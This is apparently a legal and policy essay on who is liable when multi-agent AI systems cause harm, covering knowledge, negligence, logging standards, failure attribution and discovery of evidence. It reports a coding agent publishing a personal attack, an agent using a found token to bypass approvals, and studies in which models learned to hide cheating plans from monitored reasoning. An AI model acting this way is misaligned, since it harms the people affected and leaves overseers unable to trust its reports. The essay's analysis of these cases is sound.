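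Yao describes a real incident in which the difference could matter. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts and didn't review this one before it appeared. The operator could say he didn't know about the attack until afterwards, but a negligence claim could focus on his choice to let the agent publish without review.

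Companies also let software read their mail. If the clinic sends its warning to X's published support address and an agent files it where no employee looks, X shouldn't be able to defend a negligence claim on the ground that no employee saw it. American agency law already treats notice to an employee with authority to receive it as notice to the company, even if the employee forgets to pass it on. X chose the agent to do that employee's job, so there is a good case for treating notice to the agent the same way. It is less certain that this would also give X the actual knowledge required for assistance liability.

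It is also hard to decide what a party knew when several people or programs each know only some of the facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew when deciding whether the bank had knowingly broken a reporting law. Many courts are reluctant to do this when a claim requires a dishonest state of mind, because combining what several innocent employees knew doesn't show that any of them was dishonest. This objection seems just as strong when the knowledge is spread across the memories of several AI agents.

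Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A court would then map how the system interacted with people, companies and other AI systems, and use the map to divide responsibility among its developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang describe this as a legal fiction for weighing evidence and don't want to make AI a legal person.

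Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several helper agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and didn't know about the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses, an argument that *Cox* strengthened three weeks after the article's date. Mukherjee and Chang worry that nobody will be liable because each person is distant from the copying.

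Their proposal would work best in a negligence claim. If X's agents had predicted that more requests would crash the clinic's server and sent them anyway, this would be good evidence that X could have built them to stop. Treating the prediction as X's own knowledge is harder to justify in a claim for assistance. X would then be liable for knowingly helping with a wrong that no person at X knew about, which comes close to liability without fault. A legislature might choose that result, as supporters of strict liability want, but it would be clearer to impose strict liability openly.

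### Whether the law rewards not looking

If liability depends on what a company knows, the company has a reason not to look for problems. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of being sued will discourage AI developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. This especially worries him because the public relies on those developers to discover the risks of new models.

The first of the law's two partial answers is wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it. As Ochoa explains, the Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. X would meet this test if its managers suspected that a customer was attacking the clinic and ordered staff not to open his file, but not if it had just never built a dashboard.

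Negligence can also cover a vendor's failure to monitor its agents. Suppose a vendor could prevent $200,000 of harm to strangers each year by spending $50,000 on monitoring and fixing what it finds. If it had to pay only for harm it knew about, it would save $50,000 by staying ignorant. If it must also pay for harm it should have discovered, monitoring is cheaper as long as the vendor would otherwise expect to pay for more than a quarter of that harm. The share it expects to pay will depend on how often victims can prove their claims.

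This works reasonably well for familiar dangers, such as overloaded servers and fake invoices, but is less convincing for the new risks that concern Ramakrishnan most. A claimant can't easily prove that a developer should have found a danger that nobody else had heard of, while a developer that does find it creates evidence against itself. He therefore wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate properly.

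*Cox* largely removes the legal risk of knowing about infringement, because a provider that knows is liable only if it intended the infringement. But the provider also has less reason to act on what it knows. Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers would no longer have much reason to act against repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could change providers' incentives or make some of the existing voluntary requirements compulsory.

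Under American copyright law, websites that host other people's material must promptly remove anything a copyright owner reports as infringing to keep their protection from lawsuits, but they don't have to search for infringement themselves. A similar rule for AI agents could protect a vendor that responds quickly to specific warnings, without requiring it to inspect everything its customers do.

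The rule would need to guard against bad warnings. Cox received more than 200 notices a day on average, and a company could try to harm a rival by having its own agents send thousands of false ones. If every warning obliged X to cut off a customer, an innocent patient might lose an assistant because of a false one. A better rule would require X to take a proportionate step, such as slowing its requests to the clinic while someone checks the complaint, and to keep a record of its decision. Slowing the requests would have been almost no burden on X, and it would have saved the vaccines even if the warning had turned out to be exaggerated.

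## What records a court would need

X's record of its decision would be useful evidence, but the clinic would also need many other records, most of which other companies hold. An interaction log normally covers one agent's work for one user. A claim about forty agents, or about a chain of agents from several companies, therefore depends on whether their logs can be combined into a single account of what happened.

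Srinivasan sees the lack of records as the main obstacle to claims for this kind of harm. Courts could in theory apply the ordinary rules on joint wrongdoers, but most multi-agent systems don't record the instructions and data that pass between agents. Without that record, she argues, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

### From legal questions to records

| What the court has to decide | Records that would help | Who probably holds them |
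|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent's identity, its vendor, the version of its model and its settings at the time | The vendor and the model's developer |
| On whose authority | The user's instructions, the agent's permissions, any delegation to another agent and any human approval | The vendor, the user and whoever issued the permissions |
| What passed at each handoff | The exact message, the reply and the time of each | Both companies |
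| What warnings each party had | Complaints, error messages, test results and suppliers' notices | The sender and the recipient |
| What other agents were doing at that moment | Every visitor's requests on a common clock, and the condition of the system they visited | Mostly the operator of that system |

Yao's four sorting questions can be answered with only the records of identity, authority and handoffs. A court would also want records of the warnings, because much of negligence and nearly all of knowing assistance depend on what a party knew. To decide the clinic's case, it would also need evidence of the other traffic.

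In the stroke case, the claim depends on proving that nobody sent a message, which takes more complete records than proving that somebody did. Cedar's log would show an order for a Monday reminder and nothing afterwards. Birch's log would have to show that it received the new surgery date and sent no message to Cedar. If either log has gaps, Birch can say that its agent passed on the date and Cedar lost it.

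Evidence will often be spread across several records rather than held in a single log. For the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, Yao expects a court to reconstruct what happened from configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, publication times and records of which model was running.

### Why X's complete log proves so little

Suppose X kept a perfect log of the morning of the crash. It would list 24 agents, their users, their instructions and 720 requests, all within the clinic's limit. The server could handle 1,000 requests a minute, so judging by this log alone, it should have kept running. A crash would seem even less likely from Y's log of 360 requests or Z's log of 120.

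The clinic's server log records all 1,200 requests, but it may identify the senders only by internet address. If X, Y and Z all rent computers from the same cloud company, the clinic may not be able to tell from those addresses whose agent sent which requests.

Combining the logs helps only if their entries can be matched. Suppose all the requests reached the clinic in the minute after 8:00:00, but X's clock ran 90 seconds slow. X's log would put its burst between 7:58:30 and 7:59:30. X could argue that its agents had finished before the server began to fail, and the server would appear to have failed under only the 480 requests from Y and Z.

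An expert could align X's log with the clinic's if every request carried a unique number that both sides stored. If the same request appeared at 7:58:30 in X's log and 8:00:00 in the clinic's, the expert could correct the other entries by 90 seconds. Accurate clocks would help less. The clinic received about twenty requests a second, so even if the two clocks differed by only one second, a request in X's log could match any of dozens in the clinic's.

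### What the current standards cover

Records kept under several technical standards could supply parts of this evidence. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does. In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span is a record of one operation, such as calling a tool or another agent. Each span has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, the conversation and any error.

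The format leaves important gaps. Recording instructions and messages is optional, so a vendor can follow the conventions without recording what its agent was told to do. The recorded name of the model's provider can be wrong if the request went through an intermediary. The project still marks the conventions as in development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release there as of 21 August.

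The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, governs how agents connect to tools and data. Its current version dates from 28 July 2026, and MCP's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027. According to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed the session numbers that grouped an agent's calls to a server. The protocol now recommends instead that both sides identify themselves in every exchange, but a name that a program gives for itself proves little.

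The same version fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a number that stays with a task as it moves between systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team explained before the release that one trace could follow a call from the user's application to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls. The protocol also ties approvals to tasks. A server may ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, only while it is handling a request, and the answer comes back with a repeat of that request. But MCP covers only traffic that uses it, so an agent that finds a token and sends a command straight to a cloud company, as PocketOS's did, can bypass both the trace and the approval rule.

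Google started Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). It was the protocol's first stable version, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists signed agent cards among its features. An agent card describes an agent to others, and the signature lets them check cryptographically who issued the card. A signed card is much better evidence of identity than a self-declared name. But it doesn't authorise anything, and operators still have to check credentials and decide which agents to trust (Lin, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, 2026).

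The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be permanent or last only for one task. NIST also invited views on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means preventing someone from later denying what they did. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a demonstration project as planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting views, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

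Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations give agents identities, limit their permissions, require human approval at important points, and log and monitor their activity.

| Record | OpenTelemetry | MCP | A2A | NIST | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent and model fields | Self-declared names and versions | Signed cards | Open questions | Recommends agent identities |
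| On whose authority | Little | Login rules and approval requests | Credentials an agent requires | Open questions | Recommends limits and approvals |
| What passed at each handoff | Content optional | Format of tool calls, shared trace fields | Format of messages | Questions about auditing | Recommends logging |
| What warnings each party had | Error codes | Error codes | Error codes | Not the focus | Some, through monitoring |
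| What other agents were doing | No | No | No | No | Only inside one organisation |

The largest gap, and the one that matters most to the clinic, is that a trace identifier doesn't link separate requests. It can link Alder's assistant to Birch's agent and Cedar's, because all three worked on one patient's request. The clinic's forty visitors were acting on forty separate requests, so they would leave forty separate traces, and the only link between them would be the server they visited. Even in the stroke case, the hospital's change of date may have started a new trace. An expert would then need something else, such as a booking number, to connect the two traces.

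None of these standards requires companies to keep records. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record at every handoff of which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She would also require each agent to have an identity that anyone can trace to its developer, because otherwise an injured person might not know whom to sue, even with perfect logs. Her proposal would help the patient a great deal, but it would help the clinic less unless a patient's assistant visiting a website also counted as a handoff.

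### The Flash Crash and the audit trail that followed

Financial markets faced the same problem in 2010. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, much of this within minutes. The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their reconstruction of these events on 30 September, almost five months later.

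*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* gave a central role to one investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

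Each program, like the clinic's visitors, was doing what its owner had designed it to do. The investigators also had advantages the clinic would lack, including legal power over the firms and the exchanges' records of the orders. Even so, their report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged him with manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

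In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a consolidated audit trail. Its identifiers let regulators trace an order from firm to firm and link it to a customer. Brokers must keep the clocks they use for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of NIST's time. The clinic's evidence has neither such identifiers nor synchronized clocks. However, brokers did not begin reporting to the audit trail until 2020, and the system has cost around $200 million a year to run. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors because of worries about holding so much personal information in one place.

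Lawmakers would find it harder to build a similar system for AI agents, because brokers must register before they can trade, while almost anyone can run an agent. The stock market's audit trail is also for regulators, not for people suing over their losses. If a trail for agents had the same restriction, the clinic might have to wait for an official investigation that a $120,000 loss would probably never justify.

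### Whether anyone can find the faulty step

Even with complete logs, someone still has to work out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, and experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The models' highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step.

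Zhang and colleagues define the responsible step in a way that closely resembles the but-for test. They call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the responsible one. That helps an engineer decide where to start repairs, but tort law does not favor the earliest cause, and a careless later party can be just as liable.

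The logs in the Who&When dataset contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of failure from the logs in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They built a dataset of 220 failures with complete records and tested how much worse an automated investigator performed when parts of the records were missing.

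| What the investigator could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents produced | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except what the agents received | 56% | 19% |
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| The complete record, plus the ability to run the system again | 67% | 33% |

These results are good evidence that a court needs records of both sides of each handoff. They are also a reason not to rely on an automated finding, since even the best-equipped investigator chose the wrong step two times out of three. That investigator also knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without the answer, accuracy with complete records fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. Chen and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so newer models would probably do better.

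Some of the difficulty lies in the question itself. Before they discussed their disagreements, the human experts scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They also had to follow a rule that if a later agent had the job of checking for an error and missed it, the checker was responsible for the failure. A court would not normally let the first agent's vendor escape liability on this ground. Even if Cedar had promised to confirm every date and failed to, Birch would still have been careless not to pass on the new date.

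*StepFinder* (2026) reports significantly better results on Who&When than earlier methods that relied on language models, with much less computation. It uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, then looks for unusual changes between consecutive steps, giving extra weight to early ones. That may help an engineer, but a permitted step may not look unusual, and the party that acted first could fairly object to the extra weight on early steps.

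*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers usually attribute a failure to one agent and one step but could extend the method to several interacting causes. *ASCon* (2026) does so by allowing for several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure, which is closer to what a court needs. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) is still designed to find a single decisive step, although the paper acknowledges that several may pass the counterfactual test.

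Automated investigators do better on the simpler question of whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in its task. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that makes this judgement. When the system could run code and tests, its best version scored 0.833, close to human levels of agreement. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and produce plausible defences of the agent. A court should therefore be wary if a vendor investigates its own agent with a model that nobody else has tested for this bias.

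These methods would still fail in the clinic's case. Most of them assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, but the forty agents acted at once. No single step was decisive, because correcting any one agent's behaviour would not have saved the server. An expert for the clinic would do better to add up the requests and test a copy of the server than to ask a model which agent was to blame.

### What an agent writes about its reasoning

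Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can seem to show that an agent was or was not at fault. IMDA's working group asked whether a court should accept such text, including the reasoning of Alice's agent, as evidence of causation. The group also noted that more reliable methods of looking inside a model would complicate proof.

A model's written reasoning can leave out information that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The written reasoning included the hint in an average of 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

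Training can make a model more likely to omit its plans from its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating.

Google described a similar result on 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had.

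Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of what an agent took into account than of what it didn't. If X's agent wrote that more requests might crash the clinic's server and then sent them, X would find that hard to explain away. If the agent wrote nothing about the server, both the clinic and X should be cautious about drawing conclusions from that. A court would also want to know how X had trained the model, because training that penalised awkward statements might have removed the evidence without changing the behaviour. Records of the requests, the tool calls and the server's replies don't depend on the agent's account.

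### Getting hold of the records

In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other and subpoena them from outsiders. If the clinic has only internet addresses, it may be able to sue unnamed defendants first and then ask the cloud company who was using those addresses. In England, it could seek a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which requires someone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing to identify that person. The clinic would first have to show a good arguable case that somebody wronged it, which is harder here than for a fraud victim seeking an order against the fraudster's bank.

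A right to ask for records doesn't make the process affordable, since experts who can compare three vendors' logs might cost a large part of the $120,000 at stake. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find the fault in a trained model, because the cause may lie in the amount, variety or labelling of the training data. Others replied that courts have handled difficult evidence before and would adapt. Their argument is stronger for disputes about requests and permissions than for disputes about why a model behaved as it did.

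The European product liability directive would help the patient but not the clinic. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a million log lines.

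Once a party has the records, it must show that they are genuine. US federal rules let a qualified person certify that an electronic process produces accurate records, often without testifying. The clinic's request log would probably qualify easily. An automated report that "Birch's agent caused the failure" is different because it contains an opinion like an expert's. In August 2025 the federal courts' rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707, which could not take effect before December 2027. It would require such machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for experts even if no expert testified. A method that picks the wrong step in most cases would have difficulty meeting this standard.

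English courts have trusted a company's computer records too easily before. More than 900 people who ran British post offices were convicted in cases that relied on records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. Like an agent's vendor, the Post Office controlled the system and could see far more of Horizon's faults than the people it accused could.

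### When the records are missing

In the United States, a company's duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. X's duty might begin the morning the clinic complained. Y and Z might not hear about the complaint for two months, and if they routinely delete logs after thirty days, they would have deleted theirs by then without doing anything wrong. The clinic should therefore write to every vendor at once, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

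Yao proposes requiring whichever developer or deployer controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals. If the records are missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing material would have hurt the company's case, or put the burden of proof on the company. Yao argues that the company has a conflict of interest because it is the one most likely to be liable and also holds the main evidence.

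US federal courts have limited power to presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and can't replace it. The court may then order measures to cure the harm this causes the other side. It may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A vendor that carelessly lost its logs would usually escape that presumption, and the rule doesn't apply to a vendor that never recorded anything.

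An English case, *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), comes closer to what Yao wants. A man who had worked on the company's ships claimed that noise had damaged his hearing. The company had breached its duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that a judge should look favourably on his evidence and critically on the company's, because this breach had made the noise hard to prove. The reasoning would help the clinic if the law already required X to log its requests. Without such a duty, X could say that it had broken no rule by keeping no logs.

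The European directive has the rules most generous to claimants. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered by the court. It must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

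The second presumption may matter more to the patient, because a company that kept no logs has none to disclose. But she must still show that a defect in a particular product was likely. If she can show only that Alder, Birch or Cedar probably made a mistake, the presumption may not help the court decide which of them should pay.

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which must record events automatically. Their providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not started, because an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An assistant that books appointments probably isn't high-risk anyway. Six months is also short compared with the time people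 have to sue, which is normally six years for property damage in England.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

The logs of forty patients' assistants would contain names, symptoms and appointment times. Keeping them for years in case a server fails would expose patients to leaks, and European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. This conflict reached an American court in May 2025, when the judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to keep saving new chats ended that September.

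The two kinds of case need different records, so a rule could require fewer records for each. To prove who crashed the server, the clinic needs the time, sender and number of the requests, along with the server's replies, but not the patients' symptoms. The patient who had a stroke needs the exact wording of the messages between three agents, but only those about her own treatment. A sensible rule might require every company to keep basic details of its agents' traffic for several years, and the content of the messages for a shorter time unless somebody reports an injury.

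Companies will also object that their logs reveal standing instructions, security measures and customers' names. Courts already handle this in other cases by letting only lawyers and experts see the records, or by appointing a neutral expert. Preserving the model is harder. An expert can rerun an agent with a different instruction only if the developer still has the version that was running at the time. A record of the version number is of limited use once the developer has deleted that version.

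The cost of storage is a fairly weak objection to keeping logs. Suppose a vendor's agents complete 10 million tasks a day and each task produces a megabyte of logs. At $20 a terabyte per month, storing six months of logs would cost about $36,000 a month, and storing three years of logs would cost about $219,000 a month. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of a cent per task, though making the logs searchable would cost more. A small vendor would store much less but might have to pay an engineer to set up the system.

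A company that holds its own logs can alter them before anyone asks for them. One precaution is to send an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch of records as the agents work. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the records, and it doesn't disclose their contents. It would not stop the company from leaving an event out of the original records, so an expert would still want to compare the company's log with the log of whoever received the agent's request.
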